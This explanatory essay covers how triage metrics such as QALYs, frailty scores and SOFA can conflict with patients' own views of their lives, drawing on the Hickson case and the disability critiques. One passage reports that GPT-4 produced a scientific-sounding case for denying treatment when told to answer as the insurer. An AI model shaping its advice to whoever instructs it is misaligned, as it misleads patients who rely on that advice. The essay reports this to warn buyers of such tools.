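# When AI triage metrics conflict with a patient's own account of a life worth living

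## What the conflict is and which decisions it affects

Triage means sorting patients to decide who gets treatment first or, when there isn't enough for everyone, who gets it at all. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) traces it to the battlefields of the Napoleonic era, where it put survival ahead of military rank. Hospitals and health systems now do much of this sorting with triage metrics, which are numbers used to rank patients, such as a predicted chance of survival, a frailty score, or an estimate of the healthy years a treatment will add. Software increasingly computes or interprets these metrics. A patient's own view of their life may differ sharply from what the metric suggests. Someone with a very poor score may think their life is good and want every available treatment, while someone with excellent prospects may want none.

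Disagreements of this kind are older than AI, and one of the best documented has no AI in it.

### The death of Michael Hickson

Michael Hickson, a father of five, was 46 when he died at St. David's South Austin Medical Center in Texas on June 11, 2020. Three years earlier, a cardiac arrest had deprived his brain of oxygen, and the efforts to revive him had injured his spinal cord. He was left with quadriplegia, poor sight, slow speech and a weak short-term memory, and he was repeatedly hospitalized for infections. Drawing on the family's allegations, Jones (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Hickson v. St. David’s Healthcare Partnership* that he could still laugh at jokes, sing, pray and do math with his children. On June 2 he arrived at the hospital with pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and suspected COVID-19. Three days later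 his doctors stopped trying to cure him and moved him to hospice care, which aims at comfort.

His wife, Melissa Hickson, recorded the conversation in which one of the doctors explained why. WHYY's *One man's COVID-19 death raises the worst fears of many people* and other reports quote the doctor as saying of her husband's quality of life that "he doesn't have much of one." When she asked whether he meant because her husband was paralyzed with a brain injury, the doctor replied, "Correct." He also said her husband was too weak to survive on a more powerful ventilator. The three COVID-19 patients he had seen recover on ventilators had been young and healthy beforehand, he said, and were "walking and talking."

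Hickson's family believes his doctors let him die of a treatable illness because they placed little value on a disabled person's life. The family's complaint, *Hickson v. St. David's Healthcare Partnership* (Whitburn, Pevsner, Sender and colleagues, 2021), alleges that the antibiotics were working when the doctors stopped them, and that the same hospital had successfully treated him for a similar illness three months earlier.

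DeVry Anderson, the hospital's chief medical officer, gave a different account, saying that Hickson was in multi-system organ failure and that no treatment could have saved him. (According to the complaint, the claim of organ failure is false.) Anderson told WHYY that the doctor had misused the phrase "quality of life" to mean the suffering that useless treatment would add. St. David's Healthcare Partnership's *Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) still described further treatment as futile and stressed that Hickson's legal guardian had consented to hospice.

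The guardian was a nonprofit, Family Eldercare. A probate judge had appointed it until the court could settle a guardianship dispute between Hickson's wife and one of his sisters. The sister, a family doctor, told Nicklas that she fully agreed with the move to hospice (*The Case of Michael Hickson Highlights Legal and Ethical Issues*, 2020). According to his wife, nobody asked Hickson what he thought should happen to him.

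The appeals court revived the family's discrimination claims in February 2026. Judges at that stage of a lawsuit assume the allegations are true, so the ruling does not settle which account is right. In September, the hospital asked the Supreme Court for more time, until October 23, to seek review.

No AI was involved. The only score cited in the complaint is the Modified Early Warning Score, which nurses calculate at the bedside from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and level of consciousness. The family's lawyers say Hickson's score indicated a 70% chance of survival. If they are right, the score supported treating him and the human judgment went against it, so metrics don't always count against the patient.

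In the recording, the doctor mixes several kinds of reasons. The doctor predicts that a ventilator would not save Hickson and, in remarks quoted by KHOU, describes the burden of treatment as more than two weeks of lines and tubes. The doctor also passes judgment on the life Hickson already had. Devan Stahl, an ethicist at Baylor University who listened to the recording but did not work on the case, objected to mixing these reasons. She told WHYY that whether a treatment works has nothing to do with the patient's quality of life.

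Medical decision analysis, a method that dates from the 1950s, deliberately separates two ingredients, which *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes as the probability of each outcome and its "utility," meaning how much somebody values that outcome. A patient who is given a 30% chance of survival and says "I want to live" is saying how much that chance is worth to them, not disputing the figure. Much of the difficulty with triage metrics comes from numbers that combine both ingredients, or that contain only a probability while the people using them supply the value without saying so. According to the form quoted in the complaint, a doctor advised hospice for Hickson because of his "baseline functions" as well as his prognosis. A doctor can cite poor function before an illness because it predicts death or because they judge that the life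 is not worth much effort, and the quoted words don't show which this doctor meant.

### Three decisions that people run together

In a statement quoted in Disability Scoop's *Man’s Coronavirus Death Raising Questions About Care For People With Disabilities*, Anderson stressed that Hickson's death "was not a matter of hospital capacity." The hospital had room and staff. Yet the case became part of an argument about rationing, because disability groups were then challenging state plans for sharing out ventilators. The groups had good reason to connect the two issues, but the decision in Hickson's case was different from a rationing decision, and an AI advisor that suits one can be quite wrong for the other.

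The *bedside decision* is about what is best for this patient when there is no shortage, so withholding treatment would not free a bed that someone else needs. This was the decision in the Hickson case.

The *shortage decision* is who gets a bed, ventilator or organ when there are too few for everyone who needs one, so treating one patient means not treating another. Transplant organs are always in short supply. In a disaster, hospitals may make shortage decisions under crisis standards of care, which are rules written for these situations.

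The *coverage decision* determines what a health system or insurer will pay for. It is usually a rule for a whole class of patients, written by people who will never meet them.

Suppose a treatment costs $60,000 and gives certain patients a 30% chance of leaving hospital alive, and none of them would survive without it. At the bedside, the patient can use the 30% figure to decide whether the treatment is worth three weeks on a ventilator, and other patients' chances are irrelevant. In a shortage, under a rule that favors the likeliest survivor, the figure matters only in comparison with other patients' chances. A patient with a 30% chance would lose the last ventilator to someone with a 60% chance but get it ahead of someone with a 10% chance. For a health system, treating 1,000 such patients costs $60 million and saves 300 of them, or $200,000 per survivor, and the system has to consider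 what else it could do with the money.

How much the patient's wishes can affect the decision differs in each case. At the bedside, they can decide the matter if the treatment has some prospect of working. In a shortage, a patient who wants a ventilator may still not get one, but a patient who refuses one frees it for someone else. A coverage rule is set before the patient falls ill, and the patient's wishes can at most lead to an exception. How much those wishes should count is a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing between these settings.

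Measures used for one kind of decision do get used for another. Yu and colleagues give the example of the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which estimates how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of a waste product called creatinine. Doctors use it at the bedside to reduce drug doses, and transplant programs use it as a threshold for who is eligible for a kidney, which is in short supply. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black, because the adjustment brought the estimate closer to directly measured filtration. Major hospitals began to challenge this in 2020, partly out of concern that it delayed eligibility for transplants. A national task force later recommended an equation without race. The people who built the original equation aimed for accuracy, which is reasonable for an estimate of kidney function, but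 an accurate estimate was not enough to decide who should wait longer for an organ.

Texas law treats the bedside decision and the shortage decision separately. Nicklas explains that a 1999 act allows doctors to withdraw treatment they consider medically inappropriate against the wishes of a patient or the patient's representatives, but only if an ethics or medical committee agrees and the doctors follow further steps. Under another provision, doctors need not give life-sustaining treatment to one patient if that would deny the same treatment to another. Hickson's guardian agreed with the doctors, so the hospital was not overriding his legal representative.

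A single case can still fall on both sides of the boundary. Melissa Hickson asked for remdesivir, an antiviral drug that was in short supply at the time. A hospital with empty beds may be short of one drug, and a tool configured for "normal conditions" may not detect the shortage.

### The metrics, the advisors and the patient's own account

Some triage metrics predict whether a patient will survive the present illness, usually to hospital discharge. The best known in intensive care is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, so the sickest possible score is 24. Others describe the patient's condition before the illness. On the Clinical Frailty Scale, a clinician rates the patient from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), based largely on how much help the person needs in daily life. A third kind, the quality-adjusted life year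 (QALY), counts each year of life in full if it is spent in perfect health and for less if it is spent in worse health, using weights that usually come from surveys of the general public.

Here, an AI advisor is any software that recommends or ranks treatment for patients. The simplest is a fixed score, which a hospital's record system calculates automatically from a published formula. The same inputs always give the same score. A machine-learned predictor uses a formula derived from the records of past patients. Its builders choose the records and the outcome to predict, but not the weight of each item. A large language model takes a description of the case and gives advice, both in ordinary words. It can also rank people directly. Harvard Magazine describes how Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School gave three such models pairs of simulated patients and asked which of the two to prioritize.

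Yu and colleagues argue that human values enter all of these, including the plain equation, through choices about which data to use, what to optimize and where to set a threshold. Values can also enter a language model through its instructions, because whoever writes them can change the model's priorities long after training has ended.

The other side of the conflict is the patient's own account, which is what they say about how good their life is, what they would accept to prolong it and what they would refuse. This account is usually more detailed than a yes or no to treatment. Melissa Hickson, speaking for her husband, agreed that he should not go on the more powerful ventilator, but she still wanted the hospital to try other treatment. A score that places a patient somewhere between "treat" and "do not treat" cannot represent that answer. Her answer was also not strictly her husband's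 own account. When a patient cannot decide, a surrogate decides for them, and the surrogate's report is evidence of the patient's account that may be better or worse depending on who is speaking.

In the Hickson case, others rated the patient's life lower than the family says the patient did. That is the familiar direction of the conflict, but AI can also favor more treatment than a patient wants. In The Star's *AI can’t answer this crucial question for patients*, the physicians James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel describe a retired teacher whose AI symptom checker had flagged an abnormal heart rhythm and favored an invasive procedure. The patient arrived frightened and convinced that there was only one correct path. The conversation revealed that the patient most wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those goals better.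 This is one anecdote in an opinion piece, but the pattern is easy to recognize. A system that optimizes only for the largest expected medical benefit will recommend treatment to people who would rather not have it and give low priority to people with little expected benefit.

### Who relies on the advice

The same recommendation can reach a patient at home, a clinician at the bedside, a triage committee or an insurer. Each has different interests and a different chance of noticing that the advice does not fit the patient.

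Yu and colleagues demonstrated the difference in interests with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They used the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short, but not extremely so, and whose growth hormone test result was below the US cutoff for normal but above the cutoff used in many other countries. A specialist might doubt that two years of daily injections would add much height, while the boy might think even two centimeters worth the trouble. The researchers gave the model the same case three times, telling it to answer as the treating physician, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. Harvard Magazine reports that the model recommended the hormone when answering as the physician and gave a scientific-sounding argument for refusing to pay when answering as the insurer. A buyer judging whether such a system gives good advice therefore also needs to consider whom the advice is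 for.

Patients who consult a chatbot know their own priorities, so they can notice when its advice doesn't fit them, but they may not think to mention those priorities and may take a confident answer for the only one. A clinician can ask the patient before acting on a score. A triage committee may work from a chart, with several patients to compare and very little time, so it is unlikely to consider anything the chart omits. An insurer's software may settle a request before anyone has spoken to the patient. Health insurers already use AI to automate decisions on whether to authorize care, and a 2023 class action accused UnitedHealthcare of denying claims with a flawed algorithm. Kohane told his audience that a three percent fall in authorization rates across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars. No single patient would be able to see a shift of that size.

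## Measuring benefit in QALYs, and the disability objections

A health system that sets coverage rules has to compare very different benefits, such as a drug that adds two years of life and an operation that relieves pain for twenty. The QALY puts both on one scale. Economists built it for these decisions, and hospitals seldom use it openly to choose between patients at the bedside. It still matters to anyone who buys or builds an AI advisor, because software can easily apply a budgeting formula to individual patients, and because critics of the QALY have worked out in detail what goes wrong when a metric gives a disabled person's life a lower number.

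### How a QALY figure is made

Analysts start with a description of the patient's health, usually from a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers five areas of health, which are mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels for each area, giving 3,125 possible health states. The older EQ-5D-3L has three levels and 243 states. In EuroQol's *Health Questionnaire* (2009), the mobility options run from "I have no problems in walking about" to "I am unable to walk about." A wheelchair user who cannot walk would tick the bottom box, however easily they get around.

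Each state then needs a weight. In the *time trade-off* method, an interviewer asks someone to imagine living in a given state for ten years and then dying, and to say how many years of life in full health would be just as good. If the answer is six, the weight is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. The *standard gamble* uses risk instead of time. The person chooses between living in the state for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. If they would accept a 40% risk of death but no more, the weight is again 0.6. The two methods can give different weights, because people who dislike risk tend to give higher weights in the gamble.

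For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 of the 3,125 health states. Each person valued ten, mostly over Zoom, according to the study's plain-language summary, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the other states. Economists call the resulting list of weights a value set. The participants were a representative sample of the public, so most were imagining poor health rather than reporting it. This was deliberate, because the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service in England on what to fund, wants weights from the general public. The usual argument is that citizens who pay for a health service should have a say in what it values.

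The last step is to multiply the years gained by the weight for the person's health state. Suppose two people will soon die without a treatment and will live ten more years with it. One will be in full health, with a weight of 1.0. The other uses a wheelchair, and their state has a weight of 0.6 in the value set. The treatment yields 10 × 1.0 = 10 QALYs for the first person and 10 × 0.6 = 6 for the second. If all life-years gained counted equally, it would yield 10 for each.

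If the treatment costs £240,000, that is £24,000 per QALY for the person in full health and £40,000 per QALY for the wheelchair user. NICE now works with a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000, so on these figures it would normally recommend a drug for people like the first and reject one for people like the second.

The same low weight helps disabled people when a treatment improves their health. Restoring the wheelchair user's ability to walk would add 0.4 QALYs a year, while a person already at 1.0 has nothing to gain. *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* (John, Millum and Wasserman, 2016) gives the example of two accident victims who each have 40 years to live. If paraplegia has a weight of 0.55 and an unstable ankle 0.80, surgery that prevents the paraplegia gains 18 QALYs and surgery that repairs the ankle gains 8. Few people would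 object to ranking the first surgery above the second.

### Weights below zero

The scale puts being dead at 0, so a state that people consider worse than being dead needs a negative weight. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) explains how interviewers obtain one. They offer a choice between a short healthy life and a longer life that starts healthy and ends in the bad state. If someone finds 5 healthy years just as good as 10 healthy years followed by 10 in the bad state, then 5 = 10 + 10*w*, and the weight *w* is −0.5.

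This method sets no lower limit on the answers. Researchers usually impose a floor of −1, which Schneider calls rather arbitrary, and *Drop Dead* (2020), a research paper from the Office of Health Economics, reports no agreement on where the floor should be. The older UK value set put 84 of its 243 states below zero. The share of states below zero is 2% in Zimbabwe and 60% in Singapore. A value set for England, which Devlin, Shah and colleagues published in 2018 as *Valuing health-related quality of life*, had only 5.1% of states below zero and a lowest weight of −0.285, but NICE rejected it over concerns about the data and the modeling. The 2026 UK set goes down to −0.567. Public opinion about the worst states of health is unlikely to have changed that much in eight years, so much of the difference probably comes from method.

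When a health state has a negative weight, living longer in it counts as a loss. Schneider imagines a patient in a state weighted −0.1 who could live ten more years with a free treatment. She may desperately want the treatment, but an analyst would record it as −1 QALY and recommend against it.

Averages can hide the same effect. In another of Schneider's examples, a treatment costs £38,000 per patient and adds ten years to the life of each of two patients, whose weights are 0.2 and 0.4. Their average weight is 0.3, so the treatment costs about £12,700 per QALY. Adding the patient at −0.1 lowers the average to 0.167 and raises the cost to about £22,800 per QALY, above the £20,000 threshold Schneider assumes. If that patient's weight were 0, the cost would be £19,000, so all three patients lose the treatment because the public rated one patient's state as worse than death.

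Schneider proposes that extending a life should never count as less than zero, and it is hard to find a good argument against this. Patients who agree that their lives are worse than death can refuse treatment. The public's opinion on that point only adds a reason to withhold treatment from people who want it. The change would be modest, however, because ten extra years for a patient rated 0.1 would still count as one QALY.

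### The objections

In *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), the philosopher John Harris accepted the use of QALYs to choose between treatments for one patient. If a person would rather have one healthy year than three years of severe discomfort, the treatment that gives the healthy year is better for that person. But Harris denied that the same reasoning applies to choosing between two people, because someone who would make that trade within their own life has not agreed to die so that a stranger can have the healthy year.

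Harris's best-known example involves an accident victim who can survive, but with paraplegia, and a rival patient who can have about five years of perfect health. Both want to live equally strongly. If the weight for paraplegia is low enough, the accident victim could live much longer and still gain fewer QALYs. Harris called this a sort of "double jeopardy" because the injury lowers the victim's quality of life, which then becomes the reason the victim is denied treatment.

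Harris rejected not only quality weights but also ranking people by life expectancy, because it favors the young. He held that a fair system saves as many lives as possible and shows no preference among them, and that saving lives should generally come before improving them. By a BBC program's calculation, £200,000 would buy 10 QALYs from kidney dialysis, 266 from hip replacements or 1,197 from anti-smoking campaigns. Harris distrusted any formula that seemed to recommend abandoning dialysis and hip replacements for anti-smoking campaigns. He admitted he had no satisfactory method of his own for choosing whom to save.

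Many people who reject Harris's wider position share the narrower worry about extending disabled lives. John and colleagues describe two patients who need the same liver and would each live 20 years with it. One would otherwise be healthy and would gain 20 QALYs, while the other has paraplegia and would gain 11. Many people would give them equal priority, including people who believe paraplegia lowers quality of life. *Disability discrimination and patient-sensitive health-related quality of life* separates two sources of disadvantage. A disability may shorten life, so treatment saves fewer years, and the quality-of-life weights then reduce the value of each year saved. Dropping the weights would remove only the second disadvantage.

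In *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), a US legal advocacy group, discusses the cystic fibrosis drug Trikafta. The drug greatly improved on earlier treatments, yet an influential assessment put its cost at about $1.1 million per QALY. DREDF blames this partly on the low value the public places on life with reduced lung function, which many people with the disease rate much more highly. But the weights cannot explain most of a figure that large, and the rest is mostly due to the drug's price. Even if the average weight were 0.6, raising it to 1.0 would lower the cost per QALY by 40%, to $660,000.

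DREDF's example also raises the question of whose valuations should count. People living in a health state usually give it a higher weight than outsiders do, partly because outsiders picture the loss and overlook what stays the same. Lundberg, in *Disability and Health State Utility Values*, complains that economists have debated these weights for decades with little input from disabled people. Schneider adds that members of the public are asked what they would give up to avoid a state themselves, not whether a health system should do less to save people already in it. Many might be horrified to learn that their answers had this effect.

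### The replies

Alan Williams, one of the QALY's main developers, answered Harris in a short response printed with Harris's paper. He argued that a given improvement in health should count the same whoever receives it, and that a health service has a duty to use limited resources where they will do the most good. This is a good answer to the charge that the formula favors certain people, since the formula takes no account of who they are. But his argument assumes the point in dispute, that ten more years for a wheelchair user is a smaller improvement than ten more years for somebody else.

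In 1995, Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson tried to show that the ranking is fair even to the people who lose by it. They used the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that a fair rule is one self-interested people would choose without knowing who they were going to be. They argued that such people would want to save whoever had the most to gain. Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position*, a set of notes for a philosophy course, summarizes the debate.

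The Pomona notes include an expected-value calculation that the 1995 paper left out. The same calculation can be done for the two patients above. Suppose there is only one dose, and you have an even chance of being either patient. Always saving the person with 10 QALYs to gain gives you 5 QALYs on average. Tossing a coin gives you 4, and always saving the wheelchair user gives you 3.

Harris replied in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995). According to the Pomona notes, he argued that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, and that people behind a veil could choose something plainly unjust, such as slavery. He also preferred random selection because it leaves everyone eligible to survive. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues correctly answered in *Another peep behind the veil* that a 100% chance of a 50% chance is only a 50% chance.

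John and colleagues found a weaker point in the argument by looking at whole lives. Suppose both patients are 40 and would live to 80 if saved, and one has had paraplegia from birth, with a weight of 0.55. If the rule saves the healthy patient, you get either 80 or 22 lifetime QALYs, depending on which patient you are, an average of 51. If it saves the disabled patient, you get either 44 or 40, an average of 42. A gambler would choose the higher average, but a cautious person might well prefer to rule out ending up with 22, and Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst outcome.

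A more basic problem with the calculation is that it assumes the weights from the start. If the wheelchair user values the next ten years as much as the other patient does, all three rules are worth the same 5 QALYs and the argument for preferring the healthy patient disappears. We can use the veil to work out what would follow from a weight of 0.6, but not to justify that weight.

A stronger reply from health economists is that dropping the weights would undervalue treatments that improve life without extending it. If a year with paraplegia counts for as much as a year without it, curing paraplegia counts as no benefit unless it also extends life. John and colleagues call this the "QALY trap" and trace it to a clash between two popular beliefs. One is that saving a disabled person's life is as valuable as saving anyone else's. The other is that saving a person and curing their disability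 is better than saving them and leaving them disabled. Together, these imply something hardly anyone believes, that saving a disabled person who is then cured is better than saving a healthy person, although both go on to live the same healthy life.

In *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, Beckstead and Ord argue that every ranking rule runs into a problem of this sort. They imagine two 20-year-olds, Alice and Beth, only one of whom can be treated. Alice could live 45 more years, blind. Beth could live either 60 more years blind or 35 with her sight, and she strongly prefers the 35. Counting life-years favors giving Beth 60 blind years, which she doesn't want. Letting her choose means favoring her 35 sighted years over Alice's 45 blind years, which looks like discrimination against blind people. But if we treat Alice instead, we pass over the 60 years Beth could have had for a smaller benefit,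 which leads back to the first option. Beckstead and Ord conclude that it is far from clear that the QALY approach should change.

John and colleagues think this conclusion is hasty. There can be good reasons to choose a smaller benefit, for instance when it goes to someone worse off, and Beth has no right to her preferred option when resources are scarce. Beckstead and Ord establish that every rule has some unwelcome result, but not that ranking disabled people lower is the least unwelcome one.

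The trap also matters much less when a hospital is rationing ventilators than when a health system is deciding which treatments to fund. A health system choosing between hip replacements and dialysis must put a value on better health, but patients competing for the last ventilator all need it to stay alive. If the hospital ignores quality weights, no treatment for pain or paralysis loses funding. The best argument for quality weights is about which treatments to fund, so it has little force in a shortage.

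### The alternatives

The table applies several measures to the same two people, with ten years at stake in every column. The patient-derived weight of 0.9 and the equity multiplier of 1.67 are made up for illustration.

| Measure | Healthy person is saved | Wheelchair user is saved | Wheelchair user is saved and can walk again | Wheelchair user, not in danger, can walk again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
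| QALYs | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Life-years only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal value of life-years gained | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Health years in total | 10 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| QALYs with an equity weight | 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| QALYs with patient-derived weights | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

*Equal value of life-years gained* gives each added year the same value, whoever lives it. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organization that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, developed it in response to the disability objections and calculates it alongside the QALY. ICER values each added year at about 0.85, an average for the general population, where the table uses 1. DREDF objects that the measure gives no credit for better quality of life. That is true of a simple count of life-years, but ICER's formula keeps the ordinary QALY credit for improving years that the patient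 would have lived anyway. It gives no credit for improvements during the added years, so a drug that saves a wheelchair user's life scores the same whether or not it also restores the ability to walk.

*Health years in total*, which the health economist Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed in 2020, repairs this by counting added years and improvements in quality separately and adding them up. But it produces the odd result that John and colleagues warned about. Saving and curing the wheelchair user scores 14 and saving the healthy person scores 10, although each then has ten healthy years. A buyer also can't compare the totals with a threshold set for QALYs.

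*Equity weights* are multipliers applied to the QALYs of people with a stronger claim. John and colleagues favor a moderate version, in which a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. In the example, a multiplier of 1.67 would raise the wheelchair user's 6 QALYs to 10. But somebody has to choose that number, and using it assumes that a wheelchair user is worse off, which many wheelchair users would reject. The result also depends on what the multiplier is based on. NICE multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for severe conditions, judging severity by how much future health the condition takes away. Both patients in the example would soon die without treatment, so both should qualify for 1.7. Their totals would become 17 and 10.2, leaving the proportional gap unchanged.

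*Patient-derived weights* come from people who are in the health state being valued. Schneider describes a Swedish study in which about 45,000 people valued their own health by time trade-off. Even the worst state was valued at 0.34, so none was rated worse than death. Using these weights corrects much of the undervaluing of disabled lives and answers the complaint that outsiders are guessing. The weights also lower the measured value of a cure, since people who rate their lives at 0.9 have only 0.1 to gain. Some economists worry that patients give high ratings because they have lowered their expectations. That may be a reason for caution about funding cures, but it is a poor reason to doubt a patient who says their life is worth living.

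The simplest fix for a tool that ranks people for life-saving treatment is to leave out quality weights. A tool for coverage decisions has to value improvements somehow, and its buyers should ask to see the results under at least two of these measures. If the ranking changes from one measure to another, the decision depends on a value judgment that someone should make openly.

### Who uses QALYs in 2026

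NICE is the clearest example of a public body that relies on QALYs. Its standard threshold rose in 2026 from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to £25,000 to £35,000. NICE expected the increase to add three to five recommendations a year to the roughly 70 medicines it already recommends. It can go above the threshold for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, to between £100,000 and £300,000 per QALY.

NICE has also changed the weights, confirming the new EQ-5D-5L value set on August 27, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the drug industry's trade association. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, reports that the new weights are higher on average and closer together. Anxiety, depression and usual activities count for relatively more than before, and mobility and self-care for less.

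Higher weights make extending a life in poor health more valuable, and weights that are closer together make improving it less valuable. The change therefore works like a mild version of the QALY trap. It raises the recorded value of disabled people's lives but can make it harder to fund the treatments some of them need. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports a recalculation of 39 past decisions with the new weights. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs and rose by a median of 59% for drugs that improved life with other conditions without extending it, though the second figure comes from only 11 results. NICE acknowledged that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis might lose out, and promised its committees training on when to be flexible.

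In the United States, federal law limits the use of QALYs in coverage, and insurers don't have to follow ICER's assessments. The federal health department uses QALYs to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) sets the central value of a QALY at $726,000 when future benefits are discounted at 3% a year, and $1,205,000 when they are discounted at 7%.

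These figures start from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,410 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.1 million, the department's current figure, to prevent one expected death. An average 40-year-old can expect 33.6 more QALYs, or 19.5 after discounting at 3%. Dividing $14.1 million by 19.5 gives roughly $726,000 per QALY, allowing for rounding. This is many times NICE's threshold because it is an estimate of what people would pay for safety, while a threshold has to fit within a health service's budget. Configuring a coverage tool with the regulatory number would therefore be a mistake.

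The department also partly separates length of life from quality of life. When a regulation extends lives, analysts can value each added year at $611,000 (at the 3% rate) without adjusting for the person's health. They use the QALY figure for changes in illness and quality of life.

In practice, coverage analysis disadvantages disabled patients less than the two-person example suggests. *QALYs, disability discrimination, and the role of adaptation* notes, in setting out an opposing view, that economists base large-scale recommendations on average weights, which seldom capture differences between disabled and nondisabled patients. An analysis of a pneumonia drug would normally use one average for everyone with pneumonia, including wheelchair users. Low weights count most against life-extending treatments for conditions that disable nearly everyone who has them, such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

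An AI advisor can easily undo that averaging. If it reads one patient's record, assigns a weight to their disability and multiplies it by predicted survival, it is using a coverage measure to rank individuals, which is the use Harris objected to. An instruction to maximize "healthy life-years" could have the same effect, even if the product never mentions QALYs.

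## Predicting survival with organ-failure scores, frailty scores and machine learning

A hospital that ranks patients by their chance of survival doesn't have to rate anyone's quality of life, so it avoids the main objection to the QALY. But if its score overstates the risk of death for disabled patients, they get lower priority, just as they would if their lives had been given a low weight. In one survey of COVID-19 ventilator policies, 20 of the 26 used the organ-failure score SOFA.

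### How SOFA works

European intensive care specialists devised SOFA in 1994 to describe how a patient's organs fail and recover from day to day. It scores the lungs, circulation, brain, kidneys, liver and blood clotting by the worst reading for each in the past 24 hours. *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues, 2023) lists the original cutoffs. The kidneys, for example, score 0 if blood creatinine is below 1.2 milligrams per deciliter and 4 if it is above 5. The brain score comes from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for deep coma to 15 for full alertness. A Glasgow score of 15 adds no SOFA points, 13 or 14 adds one, 10 to 12 adds two, 6 to 9 adds three, and anything lower adds four.

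SOFA's designers supplied no equation for converting a total score into a chance of death. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) quotes the designers' warning that SOFA was "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications." Later studies found that patients with higher scores die more often, and planners who needed a quick number for emergencies adopted SOFA anyway.

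### What AUC and calibration tell a triage officer

Researchers usually judge a score by its AUC, which measures how often it ranks a patient who died above one who survived. If two patients die, with scores of 9 and 4, and three survive, with scores of 6, 3 and 2, there are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The patient who died had the higher score in every pair except 4 against 6, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. A score that ranked every pair correctly would have an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin would give 0.5.

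Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed outcomes. If a tool predicts a 30% risk of death for each of 100 patients and 60 of them die, its calibration is poor. Its AUC could still be excellent, because halving every patient's predicted risk leaves their ranking unchanged.

A triage officer with one ventilator and two patients mainly needs a score that ranks the patients correctly by chance of survival. If the hospital's plan excludes anyone whose chance falls below a threshold, the officer also needs the score to be well calibrated near that threshold, meaning that predicted survival rates match actual ones. A patient deciding whether a 30% chance of survival is worth three weeks on a ventilator also needs good calibration.

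SOFA was badly calibrated in a study of 2,440 COVID patients who went on ventilators in 18 intensive care units in the southwestern United States. Raschke, Rangan and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*, tested several scores on half of these patients. Death rates from earlier research on SOFA scores gave a median predicted risk of 18%, but 65% of the patients died in the hospital or went to hospice after doctors removed the breathing tube. The AUC was also poor, at 0.59, but AUC does not measure whether predictions are too optimistic.

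### How SOFA performed in COVID-19 and in general intensive care

Sherak and colleagues studied 2,648 adults with COVID-19 who entered the five hospitals of the Yale New Haven system between late March and August 2020. About 17% died. The researchers compared how well each patient's highest SOFA score from the first 24 hours predicted death with how well age alone did. SOFA had an AUC of 0.679 and age had 0.795. Given one patient who died and one who survived, choosing the patient with the higher SOFA score would identify the one who died about 68 times in 100, and choosing the older patient would do so about 80 times.

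Among the 642 patients in intensive care, SOFA's AUC fell to 0.562, compared with 0.698 for age. SOFA's margin of error ran from 0.486 to 0.639, so it may have predicted survival no better than chance in this group.

Many crisis plans treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive. In the Yale hospitals, only 33% of patients with such scores died, so a hospital using 6 as its cutoff would have turned away mostly people who survived. Mortality passed 50% only among patients who scored 12 or more.

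SOFA did much better in Sherak and colleagues' other set of patients, 75,601 people whom American intensive care units had treated in 2014 and 2015. There it had an AUC of 0.735 and age had only 0.628. Part of the explanation is probably that COVID-19 was unusually dangerous to older people. Many patients also arrived with failing lungs and developed trouble in other organs later, which a first-day score would miss, although the researchers lacked the organ-by-organ data to check this. Planners had no way of knowing in early 2020 that a score with a decent record would do so poorly with a new disease, but a new disease is one of the main things crisis plans are for. (The result does not settle whether a hospital may ration by age, which raises objections of its own.)

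Even the better figure probably overstates SOFA's usefulness for triage. Triage officers usually have to distinguish between very sick patients, which is harder than telling a very sick patient from a mildly sick one. Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, examined 29,820 admissions to four intensive care units in Stockholm. SOFA's first-day AUC for death within 30 days was 0.80 overall, but 0.64 among the 3,635 patients who arrived with a score of 10 or more.

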